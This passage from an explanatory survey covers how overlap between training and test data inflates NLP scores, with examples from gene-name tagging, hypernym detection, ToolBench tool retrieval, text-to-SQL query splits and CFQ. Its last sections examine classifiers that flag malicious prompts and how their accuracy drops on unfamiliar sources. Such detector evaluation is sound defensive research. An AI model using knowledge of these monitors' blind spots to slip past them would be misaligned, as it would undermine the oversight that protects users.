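- "I need a flight to Windhoek on 4 March" also has five words left, four of them shared, so its similarity is 4 / √(5 · 5) = 0.80.
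- "anything cheap to Lisbon next wk?" has five words left and shares only "Lisbon", so its similarity is 1 / √(5 · 5) = 0.20.

The test set's overlap is the average of the sentence scores, 0.50. If we compare only the destinations, Windhoek scores 0 and Lisbon scores 1, so the average is still 0.50, but the ranking of the two sentences is reversed. Similarity between whole sentences mostly reflects wording, so it has to be measured separately from similarity between names.

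Elangovan and colleagues measured the overlap between training and test data in BC2GM, a collection of biomedical sentences with marked gene names. The average similarity was 33% for sentences and 71% for names. Exact repeats made up 36% of the test names (2,308 of 6,331), and the rest of the name similarity came from names that shared only some of their words with names in the training data.

They then fine-tuned BERT, which found 82.0% of the gene names in the quarter of test sentences least similar to the training data and 88.9% in the most similar quarter. The gap was smaller when they sorted by the names themselves: it found 84.5% of the names that had little or nothing in common with any training name, and 87.8% of those closest to one. For this task, familiar sentences seem to have helped BERT more than familiar names, so a developer who checks only for new names could miss the larger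 effect.

### Why contamination checks miss shared names

Many developers check for overlap before they publish a score, but they usually look for long passages of identical text. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, for example, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a guardrail, here a model that inspects an AI agent's planned actions before the agent takes them. They then searched the training data for word sequences that also occurred in the tasks and tool descriptions of two test benchmarks, using seven lengths from 1 to 13 words.

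None of the test material shared a 10-word or 13-word sequence with the training data. The overlap in shorter sequences was not negligible, which Sun and colleagues attributed to common English words and generic task terms. They took the absence of long matches as a sign that their results reflect generalisation and not memorisation.

The check is good evidence against copied passages. For shared names it is no evidence either way, because a name is usually one to three words long. The overlap at 10 words could be zero whether the test shared all its names with the training data or none of them. (This doesn't mean that the guardrail's scores are inflated. Its training tasks came from other benchmarks than the test tasks, which is already a stricter arrangement than a random split.)

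Two travel sentences show how easily a name can pass:

- Training: "I need a flight to Lisbon on 4 March"
- Test: "I need a flight to Lisbon on 9 June"

The two sentences share a city and a template, but their longest common sequence is seven words, so a 10-word check finds no overlap. Because each sentence has only nine words, a check that compared sentences one by one would show 0% overlap even if the developer tested her model on an exact copy of its training sentences.

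Lewis and colleagues found the pair "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" in Natural Questions. Each question has eight words, so a search for shared 10-word sequences can't find the repetition.

Comparing shorter spans detects shared names, but it also counts every other shared word. All nine words of the Lisbon test sentence probably occur somewhere in the training data. If we replace Lisbon with Windhoek, eight of the nine still do, so the one-word overlap falls only from 100% to 89%, even though the destination no longer appears in the training data. The result also depends heavily on the length of the span. Elangovan and colleagues compared the gene names in the BC2GM test and training sets and measured a similarity of 71% with single words, 20% with pairs of words and 5% with triples.

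A more useful check is to extract the names from the training and test sets and compare the two lists. In the travel data, the overlap is 100%. The same check works for other units, such as the places that recur in MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about travel and restaurants, and the software tools that recur in ToolBench, a collection of tasks for models that use such tools.

### Other differences between seen and unseen items

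An auditor doesn't choose which test items are unseen, and the unseen items differ from the seen ones in more than exposure. The gap between the two groups' scores is therefore an unreliable measure of how much memorisation raised the overall score.

Under a random split, the names that don't appear in training are mostly rare ones. Suppose 80% of the examples are in training and a name mentioned in the test set occurs k times in the whole dataset. The name is unseen only if its other k − 1 mentions also fell outside the training set, and the probability of that is 0.2^(k−1). This is 100% for a name that occurs once, 20% for one that occurs twice and 0.16% for one that occurs five times. The unseen group therefore consists almost entirely of names that occur once or twice. These names are probably less common in pretraining data too, so the model may know less about them regardless of fine-tuning.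 Lewis and colleagues make a related point about answers. Countries, numbers and public figures are frequent answers, so they are scarcer among test items where neither the question nor the answer is repeated from training. A model that is good at frequent answers will do worse on those items even if it can generalise to some extent.

The seen and unseen groups can also contain different types of entity. In the English CoNLL test, 85% of the mentions of people are unseen, compared with only 18% of the mentions of places. Based on Tu and Lignos's counts, people make up about 51% of unseen mentions and 8% of seen ones. Comparing the two groups therefore partly compares people with places. The gap between the groups understates the effect of exposure if people's names are easier to recognise than place names, and overstates it if they are harder.

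The trend was reversed in one of Elangovan and colleagues' datasets, where the task was to decide whether a text describes an interaction between proteins. BERT's accuracy was 88.8% on the quarter of the test set least like the training data and 77.3% on the most similar quarter. The authors suggest that the mix of classes is responsible. Half of the training texts were positive, compared with only 910 of the 6,000 test texts, and the positive test texts resembled the training data more than the negative ones did.

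Having seen a name in training also helps less when the rest of the data changes. Augenstein and colleagues trained their systems on OntoNotes news and tested them on the other corpora. Stanford NER's average F1 on seen names was 54, compared with 84 when it was trained and tested on the same corpus. On unseen names, it rose slightly, from 48 to 51. The gap shrank from 36 points to 4, mostly because the score on seen names fell. The corpora differ in period, style and labelling rules, so a name learned from one could appear in another in an unfamiliar context or with a different label. Much of the advantage of seen names therefore seems to depend on their appearing in similar text with the same labels.

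This kind of audit compares how a model does on names that were in its training data with how it does on names that weren't. It can't show how the model would have done on the unseen names if they had been in the training data. Finding that out requires moving the same names from one side of the split to the other and retraining the model.

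## Splitting the same data by word, entity or tool

Most experiments that control which names appear in the training data split one dataset twice, once at random and once so that no name occurs on both sides, and compare the scores. The task and method stay the same, but the test items differ, so one test may simply be harder. A few studies keep the test items fixed and change only the training data, which takes more work but gives a clearer answer.

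### Words that classifiers learn as category names

A hypernym is a word for a category that something belongs to, as "animal" is for "cat". In hypernym detection, a program gets two words and decides whether the second is a hypernym of the first.

In 2015, Omer Levy and colleagues pointed out that classifiers trained to judge whether one word is a category for another tend to learn which words are usually category names, rather than how the two words are related. If the training data labels (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) as correct, the classifier can learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal", even (leash, animal). This is called lexical memorization. It helps the classifier score well on a random split, because "animal" also appears in test pairs and about the same share of those are correct. Levy and colleagues therefore proposed a lexical split, in which the training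 and test sets have no words in common.

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, tested several methods on both kinds of split. They took 70,679 word pairs from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and three other knowledge bases. In one pair in five, one word names a type or instance of the other. The remaining pairs are related in other ways, such as a city and its country, so a classifier can't succeed just by noticing that two words are related.

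Some of the methods use word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the contexts in which a word occurs. Others use paths, the words that connect the two terms in sentences containing both, as in "a parrot is a bird". HypeNET, the authors' own neural network, comes in a version with paths only and a version with paths and word vectors. These are the F1 scores, in percent:

| Method | Random split | Lexical split | Difference |
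|---|---|---|---|
| Exact paths | 58.9 | 55.6 | 3.3 |
| Exact and generalised paths | 67.6 | 62.4 | 5.2 |
| HypeNET, paths only | 76.1 | 66.0 | 10.1 |
| Best classifier trained on word vectors | 74.6 | 63.7 | 10.9 |
| SLQS, not trained on labelled pairs | 58.9 | 46.4 | 12.5 |
| HypeNET, paths and word vectors | 90.1 | 70.0 | 20.1 |

Memorised words can't explain all of the 20 points that the best method loses. SLQS is a formula that compares how informative the contexts of the two words are. Apart from two settings tuned on the validation set, it learns nothing from labelled pairs, so it can't memorise that "animal" is a category name. It still loses 12.5 points, more than the classifier trained on word vectors does, so the lexical test set must be harder for SLQS for some other reason. It may well be harder for the other methods too.

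The lexical split also left fewer pairs for training, 20,335 compared with 49,475, because a pair is lost whenever its two words are assigned to different sets. If each word goes to training, validation or test at random, with probabilities a, b and c, the share of pairs that survive is a² + b² + c². Shwartz and colleagues wanted the surviving pairs in a ratio of about 70 to 5 to 25, which requires word shares of roughly 54%, 14% and 32%. With those shares, 0.54² + 0.14² + 0.32² ≈ 0.41 of the pairs should survive. They kept 28,295 pairs, or 40%.

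Comparing the two versions of HypeNET within each split is fairer, because both had the same training and test data. Adding word vectors raised the score by 14.0 points on the random split but only 4.0 on the lexical split. Word vectors were evidently much more useful when the classifier had trained on the words in the test, as expected from lexical memorization. The lexical split's smaller training set could also be part of the reason, since a classifier may need many different words to learn anything general from their vectors.

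Memorising words is not the only way to lose points on a lexical split. Shwartz and colleagues attribute HypeNET's loss to overly general rules. On the random split, the network learned specific paths, such as "X is a Y published", which it picked up from pairs ending in "magazine". On the lexical split it learned only "X is a Y" for such relations, and that path also matches "chocolate is a big problem". (They also doubt that users often ask about two unfamiliar words at once, an argument about realism that a later section takes up.)

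### The validation set needs new words too

A lexical split can fail if the developer tunes the model on a validation set that shares vocabulary with the training set. Levy and colleagues separated the vocabulary of the training and test sets but took the validation set from the training side. Shwartz and colleagues noticed that this rewarded memorisation during tuning and led to settings that were not the best for the lexical test. They therefore gave all three sets separate vocabularies, but they report no figures for the size of the effect.

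The travel developer could make the same mistake. Suppose she sets aside 50 cities for the test and is choosing between one and ten passes through the training data. If her validation sentences name training cities, a model that has memorised those cities will do well on them, and the validation score won't show that ten passes are too many. She needs a third group of cities for validation that appear in neither the training set nor the test set.

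### "Unseen" tools in the training data

A similar problem affects a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, such as a weather service. If there are thousands of tools, a retriever compares the user's request with descriptions of the tools and picks a few candidates, and a language model chooses among them. Developers often fine-tune the retriever on earlier requests, each labelled with the tool that can serve it.

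ToolBench has a pool of about 196,000 such requests, and a test set derived from it, StableToolBench, includes groups that ToolBench describes as tests on "unseen" tools. In *STUN-Bench*, Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) removed junk entries and found all 729 remaining test requests in the pool, word for word. The pool also contained other requests for each of the 172 correct tools in the two "unseen" groups that test single tools.

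Deleting copied requests does not ensure that the tools in the test set are new to the model. After 745 exact copies and 1,171 near-copies were removed, about 1% of the pool, a simple classifier based only on word frequencies was trained on 25,000 of the remaining requests. It picked a correct tool out of 3,180 for 81.7% of the test requests, compared with 58.7% for the best system that used a language model. It did just as well on the two "unseen" groups, with 82.7% and 83.8%. Such a classifier can only return tools that occur in its training data, so the tools it picked correctly in those groups must have been in that data.

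The classifier could do this because a language model had written the requests from the tools' descriptions, so requests for the same tool share many words. Near-copies were not the main reason, since the classifier still scored 77.4% after a stricter filter removed 11,800 items.

Other projects may have inherited the problem. Chakraborty and colleagues examined sixteen published methods that learn from ToolBench data and found two whose papers report excluding the "unseen" tools from training. The rest may have excluded them without reporting it. ToolRet-train, a separate collection that takes some of its data from ToolBench, contains 532 of the 729 test requests verbatim. A developer who trains a retriever on it has trained on most of the test, perhaps without ever downloading ToolBench.

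To build a test on tools that really are absent from the fine-tuning data, they applied two rules to the pool, once they had removed the copies:

- The label rule removes a request if any of its labels is a held-out tool. It removed 20,289 items.
- The mention rule removes a request if the name of a held-out tool appears in its text or in the tool information attached to it. It removed another 83,114.

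In the travel data, the label rule would delete every sentence whose destination is Windhoek. The mention rule would also delete "I need a flight from Windhoek to Lisbon", where Windhoek occurs but is not the answer.

The two rules reduced the pool from 194,107 requests to 90,704. For 309 of the test requests, every correct tool is now held out, so the word-count classifier necessarily scores 0 on them. The other 420 test requests still have at least one correct tool in the pool.

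Most of the removals made little difference. In one experiment, a retriever searched tool descriptions together with stored requests from the pool, and was scored on how often a correct tool was among its five candidates (recall@5). For the held-out tools, recall@5 was 32.1% with the label rule alone, 33.3% with both rules, and 77.5% with the mention rule alone, which left labelled requests for those tools in the pool. A developer with little data might reasonably skip the mention rule, at least for a task like this one. The rule could matter more where a model learns from names in running text.

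### The same test with different training data

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran an experiment with fixed test items. They fine-tuned copies of BGE-base, an existing general-purpose retriever, on different selections from the pool, with the same number of training steps for each. They tested every copy on the same 309 requests, using tool descriptions only.

| Requests used for fine-tuning | Number | Held-out tools included | Exact copies of test requests | Recall@5 |
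|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label rule and mention rule applied | 87,599 | no | none | 0.873 |
| Random sample of the pool without copies | 87,599 | yes | none | 0.929 |
| Random sample of the original pool | 89,760 | yes | 353 | 0.934 |

The difference between the first two rows, 5.6 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.2), is the effect of exposure to the held-out tools in training. The retriever missed the correct tools for 12.7% of requests without this exposure and 7.1% with it, so a developer who relied on the second figure would expect little more than half the misses she would get with new tools. The two models scored almost the same (0.219 and 0.224) on a collection unrelated to ToolBench, so the second was not better in general.

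In the last row, adding 353 items that repeat test requests word for word raised recall by only 0.5 points, and the interval around this figure includes zero. Nearly all of the inflation came from other requests for the same tools, rather than from these duplicates.

Fine-tuning still helped with tools that were not in the training data. In a run with a looser filter for near-copies, recall on the held-out tools was 0.764 before fine-tuning, 0.878 after fine-tuning on other tools and 0.930 when the training data included the held-out tools. About two thirds of the improvement therefore carried over to new tools.

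ToolBench's own retriever did much worse. Chakraborty and colleagues retrained it with and without the items for the held-out tools. Without them, recall@5 fell from 0.696 to 0.330 on one "unseen" group and from 0.777 to 0.307 on the other. It didn't fall on a group where most tools weren't held out (0.721 and 0.739), or when they removed the same amount of training data at random. This comparison is less clean than the one with BGE-base, because the original training set contained many of the test requests themselves as well as other requests for the same tools. The retrained models also scored well below the released retriever, and Chakraborty and colleagues couldn't find out why, so the drop can't simply be subtracted from the released retriever's published scores.

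### A comparison that came out the other way

Inflated scores do little harm if they are inflated equally for all the systems being compared. In one *STUN-Bench* experiment they were not, and the choice of split determined which system looked better.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether organisations should combine their agents' experience. They simulated five organisations and gave each 5,000 requests from the pool. Each organisation turned its requests into notes about the tools it had used, including typical requests for each tool. These notes were added to the index that the retriever searches, next to the tool descriptions. Neither the retriever nor the language model was fine-tuned, but the notes can reveal the test tools just as training data can. The table shows the share of requests for which the system chose a correct tool.

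| Index | All test tools in the pool, all requests | 172 tools held out, all requests | 172 tools held out, requests for those tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 52.8% | 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Descriptions and shared notes | 58.7% | 42.2% | 27.8% |

Sharing notes appears to raise accuracy by 6 points when the test tools are in the pool, but when 172 tools are held out, it lowers overall accuracy by 11 points and halves accuracy on requests for those tools.

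A new request resembles stored requests more than it resembles a tool's description. Suppose the index contains hundreds of old questions about rain, plus an air-quality tool that nobody has used yet and that is indexed only by its description. When a user asks about smog, the old weather questions may fill all five places on the list of candidates, so the list given to the language model leaves out the air-quality tool. The paper calls this crowding. It can't show up in a test where every tool has stored requests of its own.

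The reversal is less certain than the table suggests. With the stricter filter for near-copies, shared notes did worse than descriptions alone (48.0% against 52.8%) even with every test tool still in the pool. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that close paraphrases of the test requests had produced part of the apparent benefit. The table's figures also come from a general-purpose retriever; with BGE-base fine-tuned on other tools, shared notes lowered accuracy on the held-out tools by only 2.3 points, which could be chance.

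### New database functions and new verbs

In a related test on biomedical databases, *BioTool* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a small fine-tuned model with large models that received instructions but no fine-tuning. The dataset contains 7,040 questions, each paired with the database call that fetches the relevant data. The calls use 124 functions from three providers. The researchers first split the data at random and later by function, so that none of the functions in the second test set appeared in training.

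They scored each call by how closely the data it returned matched the reference data, with a maximum score of 100. The figure after the slash is the percentage of calls that returned exactly the reference data.

| Model | Random split | Unseen functions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 93.6 / 42.4 | 84.1 / 25.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.4 / 3.5 | 76.5 / 4.2 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 56.3 / 2.6 | 83.5 / 3.8 |

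The small model beats GPT-5.1-Codex by 37 points on the random split but by only 0.6 points on unseen functions. The random split alone would therefore make the case for fine-tuning look much stronger. On unseen functions, the small model still has a clear advantage in exact results, so it seems to have learned something about writing calls that applies beyond the functions in its training data. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion but acknowledge that new functions are much harder for the model than new questions about familiar ones.

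The two test sets are not equally difficult. GPT-5.1, which was not fine-tuned on either split, scores 21 points higher on the test with unseen functions than on the random test. The mix of databases may explain this difference. On the random test, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.5 on questions for the databases of the NCBI, a US biotechnology centre, and over 70 on questions for the other two providers, so a test with fewer NCBI questions would raise its average. The fine-tuned model lost 9.5 points on the test that was easier for GPT-5.1, so the loss may understate how much it depended on familiar functions. Measuring how much fine-tuning helps with unseen functions would also require the untuned Qwen3-4B's score on them, which the comparison leaves out.

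In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) tested whether models understand English sentence patterns whose meaning doesn't come from the individual words. For example, the pattern in "she hammered the metal flat" conveys that the hammering made the metal flat. They generated training sentences from templates for eight patterns and paired each with a second sentence. The model had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pattern, none of the verbs in the test sentences appeared in the training sentences.

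Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a handwritten test from 57% to 66%, and a Mistral model's from 49% to 63%. A harder test used sentences with the same form as a familiar pattern but a different meaning. For example, in "a famous emperor buried scholars alive", the scholars were not alive as a result of the burial. On this test, where guessing would give 33%, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose only from 33% to 39%, and the Mistral model's from 36% to 37%.

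Mackintosh and colleagues didn't also train on a random split, so the study can't show how much familiar verbs would have raised the scores. It does show that fine-tuning can improve results on new verbs, but not that the models learned the patterns, because holding out verbs leaves other words shared. When one author checked 100 of the generated examples, many of the contradictions depended on a single word that meant the opposite of one in the first sentence. A model could learn to look for opposites and apply this to any verb.

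### Why the gap varies so much between methods

The losses in these experiments range from a few points to the model's entire score. Much of the variation depends on how a method handles items that weren't in its training data. The word-count classifier chooses from a fixed list of tools, so it scores 0 on the held-out ones. Fine-tuned BGE-base, a retriever that compares requests with tool descriptions, can find a new tool from its description and lost only 5.6 points. The city-list model and the template-slot model would differ in the same way.

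A model's training before fine-tuning probably matters too. BGE-base was already a working retriever, with a recall of 0.764 on the held-out tools before any training on ToolBench data. ToolBench's own retriever started from BERT and had to learn from the fine-tuning data how to match requests with descriptions. This may be why it depended much more on familiar tools, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

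Methods with access to similar information can still behave differently on new entities. Tong and colleagues trained detectors of wrong answers on ScientistQA, a set of questions about scientists, and tested them without further training on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Their method removes phrases from the question and records how much the language model's preference between two answers changes. It scored 0.910 on questions about scientists for which the language model was known to have the relevant facts, and 0.931 on the new subjects. SAPLMA, a classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, fell from 0.671 to 0.612. But another classifier that reads activations rose from 0.730 to 0.753, so reading them doesn't necessarily make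 a detector dependent on familiar people. The new questions may also have been easier or harder, so these changes don't isolate the effect of switching to new subjects.

The same difficulty affects every comparison in which the test items change. The measured gap is really a sum:

score on random split − score on disjoint split = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty + effect of different training data

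The second term can be large, and either positive or negative. SLQS and GPT-5.1 did not learn from the labelled examples, so this term was their whole gap, about 12.5 points for SLQS in the hypernym study and about −21 points for GPT-5.1 on the biomedical questions. If these figures could simply be subtracted from the gaps of the trained models, the classifier trained on word vectors would be left with 10.9 − 12.5 = −1.6 points, or no effect of exposure, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with 9.5 + 21.1 = 30.6 points.

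Neither result is reliable, because a test that is easier for one model may not be easier for another by the same amount. Only 64% of GPT-5.1's calls on the random test returned usable data, compared with 98% of the fine-tuned model's, so GPT-5.1 had much more room to improve.

A stricter split does not necessarily produce a larger gap either. When Chakraborty and colleagues held out all 738 tools in seven categories, shared notes lowered recall on the held-out tools by 29 points, compared with 35 when they held out 172 tools. With a retriever that matches words, the losses were 11 and 27 points, respectively. The category split may have reduced crowding because the tools most similar to the held-out ones no longer had stored requests. The pools also differed in size, and the researchers advise against comparing the two splits directly.

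The travel developer can avoid most of these complications by keeping her test sentences fixed. About 500 of her 2,000 test sentences name one of the 50 cities she wants to hold out, and about 6,000 of her 8,000 training sentences name one of the other 150. She fine-tunes one model on those 6,000 sentences and another, with the same settings, on 6,000 drawn from all 200 cities, then tests both on the 500 sentences. If the model trained on all 200 cities scores 100% and the other scores 60%, having seen the held-out cities in training accounts for about 40 points of the first model's score.

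## Splitting by sentence structure or by data source

Training and test data can still share sentence patterns and a source after names are held out. If the travel developer kept 50 cities for the test, every test sentence would still follow one of her 40 templates and come from the same generator. To remove these overlaps, researchers have held out sentence or query patterns in some experiments and whole data sources in others. A model can fail such a test even if it saw every word of it in training.

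### Holding out query patterns

A text-to-SQL system turns a question about a database into an SQL query. Datasets for this task usually treat each pair of question and query as one example. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018), Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues pointed out that the same query can then appear in both the training and test sets, with different names in it and a differently worded question. In Advising, their set of students' questions about university courses, 4,570 questions share only 211 queries.

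To find the repeated queries, they first had to remove the names. "What states border Texas" and "what states border Massachusetts" lead to queries that differ only in the state. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues replaced each name or number with a variable for its type, and counted queries that were then identical as one. They assigned each of these at random to training, validation or test, together with all its questions. They call this a query split and the usual kind a question split. (The travel task has no exact counterpart, because its output is a single city. Holding out templates comes closest.)

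The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a neural network that writes the query piece by piece and can copy words from the question.

| Dataset | Questions per query | Question split | Query split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 70 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 100 | 4 |
| ATIS, flight bookings | 5.6 | 51 | 32 |
| Scholar, publications | 4.2 | 59 | 5 |
| GeoQuery, US geography | 3.6 | 71 | 20 |
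| IMDB, films | 1.5 | 26 | 9 |
| Yelp, businesses | 1.2 | 12 | 4 |
| Academic, publications | 1.1 | 81 | 74 |

On Advising's query split, the network got 5 of 705 test questions right. For 675 of the others, its output matched a different query in the dataset, except for the names. The network had evidently learned to choose from a list of queries. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also built a simple system that only picks a query pattern from the training data and fills in the names. This system scored 80% on Advising's question split, better than the network, and necessarily 0% on the query split.

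Unfamiliar names can't explain these losses, which persisted in a further experiment where variables replaced the names in the questions. A network without the copying mechanism scored 88% on Advising's question split and 0% on its query split. On GeoQuery, it scored 73% on the question split and 31% on the query split.

The score on Academic fell little because almost every question has its own query, which makes the two splits nearly the same. This doesn't explain why the network scored well on Academic's query split, since IMDB and Yelp also have little repetition and it did badly on both. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues suspect that Academic is easier because its questions all begin "return me" and its queries are built from regular parts.

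The result also depends on what counts as the same query. ATIS and GeoQuery also have versions that use logical forms, a notation closer to the wording of the question. On these versions, a query split had little effect on the system the researchers tried. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical forms, so a split by logical form can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. The researchers also think the notation encourages a model to learn how the parts of a query fit together.

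### Familiar parts in new combinations

A held-out query may contain a rare operation as well as a new combination of common ones. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, designed a split that separates the two. They call the basic elements of an example atoms and the combinations of these elements compounds. The split keeps the distribution of atoms nearly equal in training and test while making the distribution of compounds as different as possible. For both, they measure the difference with the same formula:

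divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share no items. For atoms, α is 0.5, which weights the two sets equally. For compounds, α is 0.1, so the divergence depends mainly on whether a combination occurs in training at all, not how often.

Suppose the travel developer has only two cities and two templates, "I need a flight to [city]" and "what's the cheapest way to [city]", and divides her sentences like this:

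| Combination | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| flight, Lisbon | 45% | 5% |
| cheapest way, Oslo | 45% | 5% |
| flight, Oslo | 5% | 45% |
| cheapest way, Lisbon | 5% | 45% |

Each city and each template makes up half of both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. The compound divergence is

1 − (2 · 0.45^0.1 · 0.05^0.9 + 2 · 0.05^0.1 · 0.45^0.9) = 1 − (0.125 + 0.722) ≈ 0.15

This is low, even though the proportions are reversed, because every combination in the test set also occurs in training. If she deletes the two rare combinations from the training set, the other two make up 50% each and the compound divergence becomes 1 − 2 · 0.5^0.1 · 0.05^0.9 ≈ 0.87. The atom divergence is still 0. With α = 0.5, the same deletion would raise the compound divergence only from 0.40 to 0.68.

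Keysers and colleagues applied this to CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 generated questions, many of them about films, each with a database query. Placeholders replaced all names. The atoms are the rules that generated the questions, and the compounds are groups of rules applied together. A program built the training and test sets by adding examples that kept both divergences close to their targets. It produced three splits with an atom divergence of 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.70. The researchers did the same with SCAN, a simpler set of commands such as "turn left twice and jump".

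These are the average accuracies, in percent, of three kinds of neural network:

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

A shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, because the networks trained on about 96,000 CFQ questions, and accuracy on random splits stayed above 95% even with a tenth as many. On the one split that the researchers analysed, the most common mistake was to leave out part of the question. For example, the best network left out "executive produced" when the question was about someone who "executive produced and edited" certain films.

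Accuracy fell fairly steadily as compound divergence rose, but two splits with nearly the same divergence can differ a lot in difficulty. On one of the three CFQ splits, the networks scored between 29% and 37%. The averages in the table imply that each network averaged below 14% on the other two. A developer who makes only one such split could easily get an unusually easy or hard one.

By this measure, a query split can also leave the training and test data very similar. Holding out query patterns gave a compound divergence of only 0.008 in CFQ, compared with 0.22 in SCAN. The CFQ figure is so low because the dataset has tens of thousands of patterns, and the pieces of a held-out pattern occur together in many others. A split that removes every test pattern from training may therefore leave most of the smaller combinations in place.

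Keysers and colleagues chose their training settings on a random split, and they recommend this for measuring how a model performs under an unknown shift. Tuning on a validation set with the same unusual combinations as the test set would reveal the kind of shift to expect. Shwartz and colleagues instead put new words in their validation set so that tuning would not reward memorisation. A developer can address both concerns by making the validation set differ from the training data, but in a different way from the test set.

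### Results with later models

These accuracies are dated. The networks learned only from examples of the task, without pretraining on a large collection of text, which Keysers and colleagues named as a promising next step. *CompoST* (2025) summarises the literature as showing that models, even large Transformers, consistently struggle with unseen combinations. But the studies it cites for this tested recurrent and convolutional networks, early Transformers and BERT, so they don't show developers what to expect from a current model.

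More recent evidence points to a smaller loss, at least when a model learns from examples in its prompt. *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025) compares test items that recombine elements of the examples with items that need no new combination. On the paper's two measures, Mistral-large scored 83.3 and 98.5 without new combinations, and 76.5 and 96.0 with them. These losses of 6.8 and 2.5 points are much smaller than the 2019 collapse, but the model had not been fine-tuned on the examples, so it had less opportunity to overfit to them.

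Researchers still use CFQ's splits to evaluate fine-tuned models. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses them, along with SCAN and GeoQuery, to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. But even a good result on CFQ would cover only part of what a model faces in deployment. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) points out that real questions to a database may also require a property or a path through the data that the model has never seen, so that the parts are new as well as their combination.

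### Recognising the source instead of the class

Training data often comes from several sources, each with its own style. Suppose the travel developer wants her model to reject requests unrelated to travel. She takes the travel requests from her generator and the rest from an archive of office emails. The model can now separate the two classes by style alone, and it may score 100% on a random split. But when a customer writes "Hi Anna, could you get me to Oslo by Thursday? Thanks", the model may reject it because it looks like an office email.

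This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in general. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) investigates the problem in classifiers that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts (47% malicious) from 18 public datasets. The classifiers compute a score from a language model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. The language model itself stays unchanged, so the results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuned models. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, but the data and code are available for others to check the results.

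Fomin tested the classifiers in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, each round held out a random fifth of the prompts, so the training data included every source. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, each round held out one whole source. There were 17 rounds because Fomin merged two closely related datasets.

AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on separate test sets from six of the sources. It fell to 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, where the classifier is tested on a source left out of its training data. The classifier therefore misordered about 3 in 1,000 pairs on the test sets and 88 in 1,000 on unfamiliar sources. Across four language models, AUC was 0.080 to 0.165 higher in cross-validation than in leave-one-dataset-out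 testing.

The losses varied widely between sources. The table gives accuracy for the six sources that have their own test sets. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each source.

| Source | Malicious prompts | Other prompts from the source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
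| Enron, business emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

All the Enron emails are harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of them after training on other Enron emails, and 17% when it had trained on none. A company that relied on the first figure would get far more false alarms than it expected.

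The sources are easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time from features that another program had extracted from the activations, and 89.1% of the time from the activations themselves. Knowing the source helps with the main task because 11 of the 17 sources carry only one label (malicious for six, harmless for five). Based on the sources' sizes and label shares, a classifier that recognised every source perfectly and, using only the source, always chose that source's more common label would be right about 90% of the time. It would have no basis for labelling prompts from a new source.

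Single-label sources explain only part of the gap. Fomin repeated the comparison on five sources that contain both labels and found a weighted average gap of 12.5 points, which rises to 41.1 if a sixth mixed source, in which 95% of prompts are malicious, is included. A shortcut can also exist within a mixed source if some phrasing distinguishes malicious prompts there but not elsewhere.

### What else changes with the source

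Fomin does not claim that the classifiers lost accuracy because they relied on shortcuts. Removing 14 features identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Fomin also tried to remove from the activations the information that identifies the source. This lowered accuracy on left-out sources by 1.75 points, whereas removing the same amount at random made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies the source therefore also seems to help distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones.

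Another possible reason is that a new source brings new content. If only one source contains a certain kind of malicious prompt, leaving that source out removes the only relevant training examples, and even a classifier without shortcuts could fail. Fomin's results suggest that this happens. Two sources contain plain harmful requests, and accuracy on these requests was 71.1% when one source was left out at a time and 44.6% when both were left out. The gap between the two kinds of test combines the effects of shortcuts, new content and any difference in labelling rules between sources.

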